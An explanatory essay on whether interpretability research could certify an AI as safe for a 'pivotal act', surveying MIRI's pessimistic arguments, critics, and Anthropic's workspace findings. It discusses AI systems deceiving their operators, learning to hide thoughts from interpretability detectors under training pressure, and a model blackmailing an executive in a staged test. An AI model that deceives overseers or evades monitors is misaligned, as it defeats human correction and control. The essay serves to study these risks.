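# Could interpretability certify an AI as safe enough for a pivotal act?

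## What a pivotal act is and what a certificate would have to show

Interpretability is the study of what the numbers inside a trained AI system mean and what they do. Most researchers study it for ordinary scientific and engineering reasons. A more extreme application comes from the work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked since about 2003 on the dangers of AI systems smarter than people. MIRI's writers have argued that whoever first builds such a system will have to use it to stop everyone else from building a lethal one. They call that single large use a pivotal act.

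Before giving an AI a task of that size, its operators would want reason to think it will do the task without causing a catastrophe. From here on, "certificate" means evidence, obtained before the act, that makes this outcome more likely than not. MIRI's leading figures doubt that anyone will get one by looking inside a trained network. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere have been more hopeful about this approach, though few of them promise a certificate.

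### Numbers without meanings

A neural network learns its behavior from data, whereas a programmer writes each step of an ordinary program. *Future of AI*, a chapter of the textbook Deep Learning with Python, describes deep-learning models as big curves with adjustable numbers, which training fits to data. The simplest example is a straight line, y = ax + b. To fit the line to a set of points, a procedure called gradient descent starts with arbitrary values of a and b, measures how far the line is from the points, adjusts each number slightly in the direction that reduces this error, and repeats. Gradient descent also trains language models, but these have billions of adjustable numbers, and the error is mostly the error in predicting the next piece of a text.

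Those adjustable numbers are the network's parameters, and they stay fixed once training ends. Activations are the numbers the network produces while processing an input, so they differ from input to input. If a is 2 and b is 1, an x of 3 gives 7. Here the 2 and the 1 are parameters, and the 7 is an activation. A large network arranges many such steps in layers, and each layer's activations are the input to the next.

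In the equation of a line, y = ax + b, the parameter a is the slope. A single parameter among the billions in an AI model has no comparable meaning, and nobody chose its value for a reason. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) that developers set the architecture, the kind of data and the training algorithm, and that the mechanisms that do the thinking emerge from these. He borrows from his co-founder Chris Olah the line that these systems are "grown more than they are built". Martin Wattenberg, who studies language models at Harvard, made much the same comparison in Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025). A gardener can plant a tomato seed, water it and weed around it, and still have no idea how the plant works.

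The makers of a neural network can print out every parameter and activation, but they don't know how to get from those numbers to what they mean. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and his colleague Nate Soares contrast this with IBM's chess program Deep Blue in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Deep Blue's engineers could have explained each number in the program completely, and could have predicted roughly how changing it would change the play, because they had put it there for a purpose. Knowing only the arithmetic of a trained network means understanding it at the wrong level. Someone who asks how a car's differential lets two wheels turn at different speeds needs an explanation of the gears, and a true account of the quantum fields involved wouldn't help.

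The same supplement gives an example of partial understanding. Language models used to say that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, had gathered statistics on which sentences made each activation in a small model run high, and had trained a second AI to summarise the results in English. When the model compared the two numbers, some of the strongest activations were ones otherwise associated with the September 11 attacks, dates, or Bible verses, and 9.11 does come after 9.9 as a date or a verse number. The researchers suppressed those activations and the model answered correctly. Yudkowsky applauded the demonstration, but pointed out that the same repair would have been trivial in a five-line program, and that finding a loose association for each of millions of activations is still not the same as knowing the full meaning of one.

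Almost nobody in the field disputes that AI systems are opaque. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the British Parliament that recent advances had "resolved" this problem. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, replied that almost any machine-learning researcher should have known this was false, and one of the firm's partners later conceded, when pressed, that it was. Researchers disagree about how much understanding people can recover after training, and how much they would need.

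### The pivotal act

People happily rely on systems they do not understand, such as translation software, which has a long track record and whose mistakes usually do little harm. Yudkowsky's argument is about a job with no such record, where a single failure could be catastrophic.

In a September 2021 online conversation with Richard Ngo, a more optimistic AI researcher, Yudkowsky sketched a best case in which only a very few groups have artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI with the full breadth of human intellectual ability, for between three months and two years. Afterwards too many groups have it, and one of them increases its capability to a level that destroys the world. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, his fullest list of reasons for pessimism, Yudkowsky adds that restraint among the leading groups only delays this outcome unless progress in computer hardware and software halts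 worldwide. So one of the first groups has to use its AGI to remove the danger from all the others.

His usual example is "burn all GPUs", which means releasing self-replicating nanomachines that destroy the graphics processors on which AI systems train and run. He does not advocate it. The machines would have to find chips in a complicated open environment and get many details right, and he thinks other acts would be easier to do safely. He offers the example as a mild overestimate of the power required. He does not name the act he actually has in mind, and he says that every sufficient act he knows of lies outside what people will discuss politically. How powerful the AI must be determines how dangerous it is, so anyone checking the argument has to take his word for how much power the unnamed act requires.

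The term also has a wider sense. Contributors to LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate takes place, define a pivotal act as one that makes a large positive difference a billion years later. They keep the definition strict so that nobody can call a research project pivotal because it might help a little. An AI that only proves pre-chosen theorems would advance mathematics but would not qualify, because no one has found a theorem whose proof would save the world. An AI that copied fifty researchers into computers and ran them ten thousand times faster than normal would qualify, even though those researchers would still have to solve the problem. The narrower sense, an act that prevents others from building a world-destroying AI, is the one that matters for a certificate.

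Yudkowsky thinks a pivotal act can't be gentle. If weak tools were enough to stop every other developer, people could already do it. Since they can't, the AI has to work out things that its operators could not have worked out themselves. A sponge is safe, he remarks, but building one does not prevent a rival laboratory from destroying the world six months later. The builders also can't give the AI the useful ability without the dangerous one, since whatever lets a system drive red cars will also let it drive blue cars. An AI that can design nanomachines to destroy chips can also design nanomachines to destroy people, so its safety has to come from what it is trying to do rather than from a lack of ability.

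Yudkowsky concludes from this that developers must succeed on what he calls the first critical try. They can learn a good deal from weaker systems whose failures kill no one. But he argues that at some level of capability, a misaligned system (one that pursues aims its makers did not intend) would kill everybody, leaving no one to apply the lesson. The operators also can't train the AI on the real task by letting it fail repeatedly and correcting it, so good behaviour learned under safe conditions has to carry over to dangerous ones the AI has never met. Yudkowsky does not claim that this is impossible in principle, and writes that he would expect people to manage it with a hundred years and unlimited retries.

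Ngo questioned the link between power and danger. He suggested a different pivotal act, having an AI make progress on alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the intended aims) faster than people can. Such a system would solve intellectual problems without necessarily acting on the world, and he found it plausible that AI could become much better than humans at understanding things while staying less inclined to pursue goals. Yudkowsky answered that this would be more dangerous, since an AI that solves alignment has to write AI code and model human psychology in detail. He would rather run one that only engineers nanosystems. He conceded that if a machine-readable proof of a single hard theorem would somehow save the world, a shallow system with a vast memory for proof patterns might supply it safely. They disagreed about how far an AI's useful abilities can exceed its dangerous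 ones, and neither had an experiment that would settle the question.

Another objection to the whole plan applies no matter what the AI is like. The essay *Pivotal act intentions* argues that a team planning to shut down its rivals by force will breed distrust in its own ranks and feel pressure to act rashly before competitors can stop it. MIRI itself has moved away from such plans. It had earlier placed much more hope in solutions using an aligned AI, but in its 2024 strategy update it put its effort into an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. A halt would make the pivotal act unnecessary, at least for as long as it held.

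### From readable designs to trained networks

MIRI at first wanted developers to build something other than trained networks that somebody would then have to decipher. In its December strategy statement, MIRI (2017) reasoned backwards from a good long-run future. It argued that humanity would need a stable period to think, and that the period of acute risk would have to end first. Ending it would probably take some new technology, which was most likely to come in time from an AGI that carried out a limited set of science and engineering tasks. MIRI called this a "minimal aligned AGI". After readers misunderstood the phrase, *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”* explained that "minimal" meant the fewest capabilities needed to carry out the tasks, along with as much safety work as possible, and that MIRI had no plan to build the system itself.

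The 2017 statement also set out how well the builders would have to understand such a machine. They should know how it breaks problems down, which part works on which problem, and how the parts interact. They should be able to account for where all of its serious computation goes, much as designers of secure software can explain simply why their software has no unforeseen holes. They should change the design only in ways that keep such an account possible. MIRI expected that most approaches to AGI could not be made this understandable later without delays of several years, so it wanted leading developers to choose understandable designs early.

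That year MIRI began a research programme to make such designs conceivable. *2018 Update* (Soares, 2018) described part of it as a search for new foundations for optimization that would be transparent from the outset and replace gradient descent. Soares did not expect them to match existing methods in speed or cost. But he argued that even with major advances in making current systems robust, an AGI built on similar principles would remain too opaque to align in practice. MIRI kept the technical details private, so outsiders can judge the work by little except its result.

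In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares, by then reporting as executive director, wrote that the project had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left to keep their main efforts on it. He was unsure whether to blame the execution, the difficulty of the subject or the theory behind it. Part of the problem was that the work was going too slowly, given how soon he thought AGI might arrive. Some of his colleagues still hoped to rescue the ideas. Meanwhile, the rest of the field kept training networks by gradient descent, and anyone who wanted to trust a powerful AI would have to find grounds for trusting a network trained that way.

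### Three grounds for confidence

Soares later asked people with a plan to imagine that they are about to launch an AGI and believe, with at least 50% confidence, that it will carry out a pivotal act that ends the period of acute risk in a good way. He then asked what that belief is based on. He sorted the possible answers into checking the AI's output, understanding its cognition, and relying on its record in similar tasks, though he acknowledged that this sorting was rough.

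Checking the output means having people review the AI's plan before anyone carries it out. Soares thinks this fails because the reviewers could not tell what the plan does. Suppose the AI produces an enormous string of instructions that decodes into recipes for DNA, which code for a protein factory, which builds a general-purpose nanofactory. A reviewer might follow each step and still be unable to confirm that the string does nothing else. In the MIRI essay, Yudkowsky makes the related argument that if people can fully foresee an AI's actions in a domain, the AI is weaker than they are in that domain, and so is no use for an act they could not have devised.

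Soares's other complaint about checking is that a real plan branches. The plan might be to set up a laboratory, do experiments, think about the results, and keep going until the AI finds some way of building the machines. A reviewer who approves this plan still knows very little about what the AI will do, because almost everything depends on how it will think when the results come in. So the reviewer still needs to understand the AI's cognition.

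People trust most tools, and most other people, because of their track record. Soares rejects this basis for trusting an AI with a pivotal act, for two reasons. First, he knows of no pivotal act with safe analogues on which an AI could practise, and has heard no realistic proposal for one. Second, an AI clever enough to design the technology for a pivotal act is probably clever enough to notice when the stakes are real. If it meant to kill its operators, it would have every incentive to behave well in practice runs, so good behaviour there is weak evidence of how it would behave during the act itself.

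Much of this depends on Soares's assumption, which he states openly, that early AGI systems could gain a decisive advantage over the rest of the world. Many people in the field instead expect smoother progress, in which no single system gets so far ahead. In that case, each new task might differ only a little from the last, and a track record would justify much more confidence than he allows. He admits that he has trouble picturing such a world and is therefore a poor guide to where confidence would come from in it.

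The remaining option is to understand the AI's cognition. The operators might not know exactly what the AI will do, but they would know how it arrived at its plan and which possibilities it searched, and could see that killing people played no part in it. Soares expects this to fail too, because developers train minds without much grasp of how they think, but he calls it the weakest of his three rejections. He also sees many people concentrating their efforts on this approach. Several of the proposals he discusses are hybrids, in which researchers test a tool for reading an AI's thoughts on cases where they can check the answer, then trust it on a case where they can't. A certificate from interpretability would almost certainly take that form, so Soares's doubts about track records would also apply to the tool's record.

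### How high the bar is

Yudkowsky denies that MIRI demands certainty, though people often assume it does because it considers alignment nearly hopeless. He writes in the MIRI essay that he will accept an AGI that can carry out a pivotal task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than one billion people. He adds that anyone who got that far could probably bring the risk below 5% with slightly more effort, because nearly all of the difficulty lies in avoiding near-certain death for everyone. Soares asks for at least 50% confidence in a good outcome and calls it crazy to demand proofs.

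Yudkowsky's bar sets the limit at a billion deaths, so an act that killed several hundred million people would still meet it. Soares's bar is much stricter because it requires the act to end the danger "in a good way". Both bars also require the AI to succeed at the task, so a system that sat idle and harmed nobody would not be certified. MIRI's 2017 demand for a full account of the system's workings sounds far stricter, but it is probably a view about how builders could become confident at all, not about how much confidence they need.

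So the dispute is over whether anyone can reach even modest confidence that a very powerful system is safe. How much evidence that takes depends on how likely the system was to be safe before testing. Suppose, for illustration, that only 5 in every 100 AIs capable of a pivotal act would carry it out without catastrophe, and that a test of their internals passes all 5. For a pass to mean at least even odds of safety, the test can pass no more than 5 of the other 95. Its miss rate, the share of unsafe systems it passes, must therefore be about 5% or lower. If half of such AIs were safe, any test that unsafe systems failed more often than safe ones would be enough. Yudkowsky and Soares start from something nearer the first case, or worse, and many of their critics from something nearer the second. The two sides could agree about every experiment on a test and still disagree about whether passing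 it is enough. Experiments can also measure the miss rate only on systems whose failure would not be catastrophic.

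## MIRI's case that interpretability would come too late and prove too little

In early September 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky took questions from invited, mostly anonymous guests in an online chat, which MIRI published as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*. Asked about the growing community of AI safety researchers, he described the situation as "very grim". He said almost everyone was avoiding the hard problems and doing work that would be useless once AI became superintelligent. He expected Chris Olah, the Anthropic co-founder whose work on reading neural networks had helped start interpretability research, to get "far too little done far too late", but called him "exceptional in the field" for at least working on a path to something important.

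Yudkowsky expected that when a dangerous AGI arrived, researchers would be able to show some interesting pattern in the attention of layer 47, but not to say whether the AGI was plotting to kill everyone. (Attention is the mechanism a language model uses to pick out which earlier words matter for the current one.) A guest protested that people solve big problems by solving many small ones. Yudkowsky replied that they probably valued small steps over decades about equally, and that they differed because the guest expected AGI to come later and alignment to be easier. So by his own account, much of his pessimism about Olah's programme came from how little time he thought researchers had.

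He set out the case at more length in June 2022, in points 25 to 33 of MIRI's *AGI Ruin*. Several of those points concern the difficulty of vetting a powerful AI by its outputs, since an AI that understands its own situation can choose what to show people, even about how clever it is. That leaves its thoughts. The remaining points give reasons to doubt that reading those will save anyone, and together with what he said in the chat they amount to six claims:

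1. Understanding of neural networks will lag behind their capabilities.
2. Research will yield facts about mechanisms, and no answer to whether the AI is planning to kill people.
3. A powerful AI will think in concepts too alien to translate.
4. Finding a murderous plan in a medium-strength AI won't tell anyone how to build a strong AI without one.
5. Training an AI against a detector of bad thoughts also favours bad thoughts that the detector misses.
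6. If a careful laboratory refuses to run a dangerous AI, a rival will run one.

Even a perfect interpretability tool would not refute the claims about medium-strength systems or rivals, because both concern what people can do after they learn that an AI is unsafe. A certificate is a finding that one particular AI is safe enough, so the other four claims matter more for certification.

Soares is less confident in this part of the case than in his objections to checking outputs or relying on a track record. Part of his argument is about AI risk in general rather than interpretability. He thinks almost any goal gives an AI reasons to behave dangerously, so things go wrong by default, and he doesn't see the people and institutions around AI doing nearly enough to prevent that.

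### Whether understanding can catch up

Yudkowsky argues that if at most two years separate the first AGI from the one that destroys the world, researchers need to have most of their understanding before the first one exists. Even a lucky breakthrough, he said, would take time to turn into anything usable.

In the 2025 online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, he and Soares gave rough figures for how far interpretability falls short. They guessed that it had about 0.1% as many people as the work of making AI more capable, and 0.01% as much money. They also guessed that the field had come between 1/50th and 1/5,000th of the way to handling the big problems in AI. They put its understanding of AI at less than one-thousandth of what Deep Blue's engineers knew about their program, but admitted that they hadn't calculated this. They counted the Transluce demonstration about the numbers 9.9 and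 9.11 as a triumph, but compared it to climbing one foot of a thousand-foot mountain.

Nobody can check the guess that interpretability is between 1/50th and 1/5,000th of the way along, because the range spans a factor of a hundred and progress has no agreed unit. If understanding doubled every year, the field would finish in about six years from the high end of that range and in a little over twelve from the low end. Some forecasts of AGI would leave time for six years of work but not twelve. Yudkowsky and Soares add that each generation of models is usually much more complex than the last, so the distance left to cover may be growing.

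MIRI still supports interpretability research. It writes that about a decade earlier, it told a major philanthropic foundation that if the foundation could find a way to spend a billion dollars on interpretability, it absolutely should, and MIRI would still recommend this. It thought the money would achieve more there than in MIRI's own research, because established scientists could easily enter the field and a grantmaker could tell good work from bad. The foundation did not take the advice. Some of interpretability's lag therefore comes from neglect, and money could reduce it.

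David Bau, a computer scientist who studies the insides of neural networks, gives a reason to expect faster progress. He told Persuasion that a neuroscientist can spend five years on a handful of neurons in a mouse, while a computer scientist can look at billions of signals in an artificial network within minutes. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this advantage suggests AI is unusually hard to interpret, because biologists and neuroscientists can't read out every atom or every firing and still know more about their subjects than anyone knows about AI. They grant that biology is also older and has had far more funding. Bau himself says the challenge is to make sense of so much data, so access to the signals may not be what limits progress.

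Progress since 2022 has been uneven. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* reports that by 2024 and 2025, methods that had worked on deliberately simple networks were failing on real language models, and teams that mapped the concepts in the same model produced different maps. In July 2026, Anthropic's researchers published the Jacobian lens. For each layer of a network, this method estimates how changes in the activations affect the words the model eventually produces, averaged over many contexts. The researchers used it to find a small workspace that holds at most a few dozen unspoken concepts at a time, which the model uses to reason in several steps. When they replaced France with China in that workspace, the model's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency changed to match.

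The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *No Space Like J Space* (2026), called this a major advance and said it had changed his understanding of language models quite a bit, which rarely happens. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* reports that the core claims also held on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model whose parameters anyone can download. MIRI's forecast depends on the current pace continuing, but research that stalls for two years and then jumps is hard to extrapolate. The jump also doesn't show that interpretability will be ready in time.

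### From mechanisms to intentions

Even with unlimited time, researchers might end up with the wrong kind of knowledge. In the 2021 chat, a guest proposed that people could check an AI's reasons for thinking a nanomachine design was safe without producing the design or the reasons themselves. Yudkowsky replied that an untrustworthy superintelligence could fool anyone who read its arguments, so people would need grounds for trusting it before reading them. Access to the network's numbers doesn't provide those grounds unless someone can explain how to get from the numbers to a trustworthy design. It seemed to him that proposals to understand some of the AI's thoughts, and then trust the output of the much larger system around them, left out that explanation.

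Soares similarly worries about trusting a system because its reasoning is made of small, human-like pieces. If such pieces can add up to a system that designs nanotechnology for a good purpose, they can presumably also add up to one that designs it to kill everyone. The operators would have to know which they had, and they couldn't learn that just by being familiar with each piece.

A safety certificate would also have to rest on a search that found nothing. A researcher who finds a plan to kill people in an AI's activations has clear evidence of danger, but finding no such plan is evidence of safety only to the extent that her methods would have detected one. A plan would be harder to detect because, according to point 28 of the MIRI essay, people cannot mentally check all the possibilities that an AI examines in a field where it is smarter than they are. Even a faithful record of its thoughts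 would contain steps whose purpose they couldn't judge.

All of this assumes that answering the question about killing requires a nearly full account of the system, which may not be true. Deep Blue's engineers knew far more about their program than anyone needs for slightly better than even odds, and a tool aimed at a single property could ignore most of a network's workings. In Anthropic's workspace experiments, for example, researchers located the model's recognition that it was in a test and removed it. In some cases the model then behaved worse, including in a staged scenario where it had the chance to blackmail an executive. This finding about a mechanism bears directly on what the model might do when the stakes are real.

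But the workspace carries only part of the model's processing. When the researchers disabled it, the model stayed coherent and kept most of its abilities. Mowshowitz suspects that a cruder, automatic sense of being tested remains without the workspace, and he relays another observer's point that looking only at the workspace misses most of the model's thinking. Researchers can therefore conclude much less from not finding a worrying concept there than from finding one.

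### Alien concepts

Yudkowsky also doubts that people could understand an AI's thoughts even if they could read them. In point 33 he calls the AI "utterly alien on a staggering scale". He writes that nobody knows what GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, is thinking, partly because its numbers are opaque and partly because what they encode would probably not translate into human thought. He is not reassured that such models learn from human writing. In point 32 he argues that words trace only the surface of what people think, so a system that became powerful by imitating words would need inner machinery that no text reveals.

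In 2021 he told his guests that AGI would probably look more like MuZero, a DeepMind system that mastered games by playing against itself, because more computing power would improve such a system in a way that he didn't see in GPT-3. A system trained without human text has little reason to form human concepts. But the most capable systems since then have been language models, and the claim looks weaker for them because they need some representation of Catholicism or the Eiffel Tower to predict what people write about it. However, developers now also train these models heavily by trial and error, which could move them away from human ways of thinking.

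*Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, an April 2023 LessWrong essay by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn, listed several successes in interpreting neural networks. Researchers had found neurons that responded to Pokémon or to Catholicism, and had worked out the complete algorithm in some small networks. They had also altered a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and steered a maze-solving program towards new goals by changing a single activation. The statement in point 25 of the MIRI essay that people have "no idea" what goes on inside these systems was, taken literally, already an exaggeration when Yudkowsky wrote it.

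Yudkowsky knew about the Eiffel Tower experiment and did not think it counted against his claim. He explained why in a question he wrote for Manifold, a site where people bet on forecasts, titled *By the end of 2026, will we have transparency into any useful internal pattern*. The question is whether anyone will find something inside a language model whose meaning would have been unfamiliar to AI researchers and cognitive scientists in 2006. The Eiffel Tower fact does not qualify, because the pioneers of AI could already write down which country a building was in. The altered model could also give directions to the tower from Berlin, but the researchers had not shown how it did that. Map coordinates wouldn't count, nor would any statistical method known by 2006. He wants some part of whatever lets these models talk like a person, which no earlier program could do. In May 2026 traders put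 the chance at 26%.

The question is a fair attempt to make his claim testable, but he judges the answer himself, and the test has little to do with safety. Deceiving one's supervisors is a very old idea, but a tool that reliably recognised a plan to do so would be valuable even if everything it found would have been familiar in 2006. Anthropic's workspace might also fail the test, because psychologists have had theories of a global workspace in the human mind since the 1980s.

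Researchers can also misinterpret an AI's concepts. They look for concepts they recognise, and the name they choose may fit only some of the cases. A feature is a pattern of activations that seems to stand for one concept. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a feature that researchers took to mean "God". On closer inspection, it might respond to anything vaguely religious or awe-inspiring, or to text with no logical connection to God. English labels could therefore make an AI's concepts look less strange than they are.

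### Whether another kind of AI would be easier to read

1a3orn mainly argues that there is probably no substantially more readable kind of AI that developers could switch to, and that hoping for one distracts people. 1a3orn also objects to the phrase "giant inscrutable matrices", which Yudkowsky and others use for the grids of numbers inside a network, saying it makes the networks sound more mysterious than they are.

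1a3orn starts by observing that every general intelligence so far consists of a vast number of simple, similar units connected to one another. Animals became clever by adding neurons, to the point that humans' large heads make birth dangerous. Programmers spent decades building specialised systems for recognising images or translating languages, and then networks that a student could put together overtook them within a few years. 1a3orn admits that this isn't proof. But if general intelligence does need masses of connected units, then matrices are the most readable form available. Biological neurons are much harder to follow because they fire at irregular times. In an analog device, which stores its values in physical components, just reading the strength of one connection might be a large job.

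1a3orn then argues that most of the difficulty comes from what the network learns. Image models build up from lines to curves to eyes to faces, and researchers can follow the sequence. Text is harder to follow because people can write about anything that exists, could exist or couldn't exist. A system that predicts all of human writing as well as GPT-4 does must encode an understanding of the entire world, and 1a3orn predicts with high confidence that any such system would be hard to read at first, whatever it was made of. On this view, calling the numbers inscrutable mistakes the observer's lack of understanding for a property of the numbers. An astronomer in 1600 might have called Tycho Brahe's enormous tables of planetary positions inscrutable too, but Kepler found his laws in them.

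A critic commenting on *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* argued that neural networks beat other designs only at "blind development", when nobody knows in advance what kind of algorithm a problem needs. 1a3orn replied that entering a domain blind and adapting to it is basically what intelligence is.

MIRI's experience fits this view, since its own search for a transparent replacement for gradient descent largely failed. Yudkowsky conceded part of it in 2021, when he told a guest who favoured mathematical proofs that even tidier representations, if a machine learned them, would come without comments and match human concepts badly. But if a network is hard to read because of how much it knows, an AI that knows enough to carry out a pivotal act will be harder to read than GPT-4, and so harder to certify. 1a3orn acknowledges that the conclusion could be very bad news for people who expect AGI soon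 and are pessimistic about interpretability.

### What people could do with a bad finding

In point 26, Yudkowsky supposes that researchers manage to read a medium-strength AI and discover that it is planning to kill everyone. He thinks this would only mean "dying with more dignity", because knowing that one network has a murderous plan does not show anyone how to make a stronger network without one. The 2025 supplement says more mildly that understanding what AIs think would help enormously with alignment but would not be a full solution. The book takes this up in a chapter called *An Alchemy, Not a Science*, a title that reflects its view of current methods.

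Besides raising the alarm, a reliable reader would let developers compare training methods by the thoughts they produce, or train several AIs and keep one that had no such plan. 1a3orn quotes researchers who found it surprisingly easy to remove a maze-solving network's attraction to cheese. They tried the simplest approach they could think of on the first network they looked at, and it mostly worked. They wrote that something equally simple might remove deception from a sophisticated model. Removing the attraction to cheese was a much easier case, because the researchers knew which behavior they were looking for and the network could not detect that it was being studied.

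Yudkowsky doubts that such repairs would survive as an AI became more capable. He asked his 2021 guests to imagine training a young AI to expect that 2 + 2 = 5 in some special contexts. If developers then made it far more capable without retraining it, its general grasp of arithmetic would very likely override the exception. He expected the same of an AI that had learned, while weak, not to manipulate people in ways they could detect. Once it was much cleverer, its general skill at finding ways to get results would lead it to manipulate them in ways they couldn't detect. One unconvinced guest thought that a system useful for complex problems would need deeper corrections than that, and that designers who were paying attention would see signs of trouble beforehand.

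Some faults may not exist yet in the medium-strength AI. Yudkowsky estimates in point 13 that if deceiving the programmers is a typical alignment problem in how early it appears, around half of a superintelligence's alignment problems will first appear after deception does. Researchers could try to provoke the later problems in advance, but they would have to foresee all of them, produce them in the right form, and find solutions that still worked on the stronger system. He says this sounds "possibly kinda hard".

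Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, takes more comfort from the gradual development of models. Companies have released many versions, each somewhat more capable than the last, and he argues in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* that they can improve their safeguards along with the models. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, another alignment researcher quoted in the article, thinks developers can fail many times and still be fine, because new models cost too much for any single one to give its owner a decisive advantage over the rest of the world.

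If Garriga-Alonso is right that no AI will have a decisive advantage, that would be good news, but no AI could then carry out a pivotal act, so nobody would need the certificate. Otherwise, whoever holds the powerful AI can't count on the repeated failures that his optimism depends on.

### Training against the detector

In point 27, MIRI argues against guiding training with a mind-reading tool. Suppose a detector gives a high score to thoughts about deceiving the operators, and developers train the AI to lower that score. Gradient descent could lower it by removing the deceptive thoughts or by storing them in a form the detector doesn't recognise. Training rewards both equally, so it may produce some of each. The developers would then see a lower score but couldn't tell how much of the improvement was real.

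The danger depends on how a laboratory uses the detector. In the earlier illustration, 5 of every 100 candidate AIs are safe, and a test passes all of those and 5% of the rest, so about half of the AIs that pass are safe. If the laboratory trained one candidate after another and stopped at the first that passed, that AI would still have about an even chance of being safe, provided that each candidate was a fresh draw and nobody changed the training in response to earlier failures. If such changes raised the share of unsafe AIs that pass to 20%, only about one passing AI in five would be safe. At 50%, it would be fewer than one in ten.

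Picking from independent candidates is much safer than training against the detector. In practice, though, a laboratory whose models kept failing would be strongly tempted to change its methods until one passed, which applies the same pressure more slowly. It could keep a second detector out of training, but that wouldn't help much unless the second detected different signs, since the pressure to pass the first may have taught the AI to hide from both.

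Some developers are considering the riskier use, which many people on LessWrong call "the Most Forbidden Technique". After Goodfire, an interpretability company, wrote about using interpretability in training, Benson (2026) asked on LessWrong, in *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, whether the company was moving toward that use. Benson worried that optimization pressure on any interpretability technique eventually degrades it, and noted that Goodfire says it knows the risks.

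Mowshowitz has a related worry about one of Anthropic's experiments with the workspace. The researchers trained a model to state suitable ethical concepts if someone interrupted it partway through an answer, and this brought those concepts into its unspoken reasoning too. He found the result fascinating but was alarmed by the prospect of using it. The method checks what the model says about its thinking and doesn't use the detector, but it relies on those statements staying connected to its actual thinking. He expects that with enough pressure, a model would learn to recite the right considerations without thinking them, and the workspace would no longer be a guide to its reasoning.

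The same research gives some support to a more hopeful view. Anthropic's team trained models to have hidden flaws and found traces of them in the workspace during ordinary conversations. They cautioned that this worked because the flawed behavior had not yet become automatic, and that more practice might hide it. Mowshowitz agrees that a capable enough system under enough pressure would hide unwanted thoughts. But he expects researchers to catch signs of this as it happens, and he thinks scheming is much harder for a model that can't reason about it explicitly. The argument in point 27 establishes that the pressure pushes toward evading detection, but only experiments can show how much of it a particular detector can take before it fails.

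### Rivals

The last claim is that the world would still be in danger if a laboratory found a murderous plan in its AI and refused to go on. In 2021 Yudkowsky guessed that DeepMind would build AGI first. He said someone, possibly China or France, might immediately steal the code. Otherwise another group would get there within about a year. If that group was Anthropic, he could imagine it holding back too. A couple of years later the technology would begin to reach Facebook's AI laboratory, hobbyists and various intelligence agencies, and he couldn't see how the world would survive past that point. He was picturing an AI that anyone could make more powerful by adding computers. The first three groups to have it might all keep it at a safe level, but the fourth would increase its power beyond that.

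This also puts pressure on whoever issues the certificate. A laboratory that fears theft or a faster rival has a reason to accept weaker evidence and launch early, which Yudkowsky listed as another way everyone could die.

He was not entirely pessimistic about coordination. In a preface to the transcript, he passed on a reminder from Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, that people who think coordination is impossible won't attempt it. He added that at least some of the leading people at DeepMind and Anthropic would probably rather coordinate than destroy the world. Interpretability might make that easier. A laboratory that could show its rivals an AI's plan to kill them, in a form they could check on their own systems, would have a much better argument for stopping than one with only a theory. In point 26, he assumes that DeepMind stops and Facebook carries on, which leaves out the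 possibility that interpretability would help persuade Facebook to stop too.

MIRI now works mainly on persuading governments to stop all AI developers at once. In its June 2026 newsletter, *Announcing: AI StopWatch*, Horowitz Friedman and Bensinger (2026) highlighted a statement from Anthropic that the world would benefit from an option to slow or pause frontier AI so that alignment research could keep up, and urged readers to ask their political representatives to support an international halt. By the autumn, AI chief executives and more than a thousand employees had also called for a possible slowdown. An effective halt would keep rivals from running an AI that a careful laboratory had refused to run, and would give interpretability researchers time that Yudkowsky never expected them to have, but calls for a slowdown do neither until someone acts on them.

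## What interpretability researchers have hoped for and promised

Interpretability researchers have seldom claimed that they could certify an AI as safe enough for something like a pivotal act. Their hopes range from a useful check before release to a complete translation of a network into readable code. Some of the people who did most to popularise the field now expect much less of it.

### A second chance before release

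In 2019 Chris Olah led a team at OpenAI that studied how neural networks recognise images. He had said little publicly about how this work might help with AGI, so Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, discussed it with him at length and summarised his understanding of Olah's views in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019). Olah called the summary "pretty accurate" in a comment on the post. He asked readers to credit many of the ideas to a wider group around the online journal Distill, and said that not everyone in that group shared his views on safety.

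His main hope was auditing. Before releasing an AI, its developers would use every interpretability tool they had to see what it had learned. If they found something dangerous, they would discard the AI and train another. Hubinger calls this a mulligan, the golfer's word for a free second shot. This directly answers Yudkowsky's point about the first critical try, because when an AI fails an audit, its developers lose only what they spent training it. But Hubinger adds that auditing works as long as the AI isn't actively trying to deceive the tools, and Yudkowsky is worried about AIs that would try to.

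Olah's team measured its progress with an auditing game. One researcher alters a network, for example so that it labels any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another has to work out the alteration from the network's internals, without looking at the pictures the network mislabels. Olah hoped that reliable success in this game would carry over to catching alignment problems. But an image classifier cannot detect that it is being audited, so the game did not test the case that Hubinger had set aside.

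*Transparency and AGI safety* describes a hypothetical perfect audit, in which people could read all the knowledge stored in a network's parameters. They might find that an AI meant to run a paperclip factory had been learning about biological weapons, and decline to use it. The essay says "we're nowhere near" this. One commenter objected that an AI could assemble a weapon from pieces of knowledge that did not look like weapons knowledge. Even without that problem, the audit would not be enough for a pivotal act, because the AI would have to know dangerous things and the auditors would need to find out what it intended to do with them.

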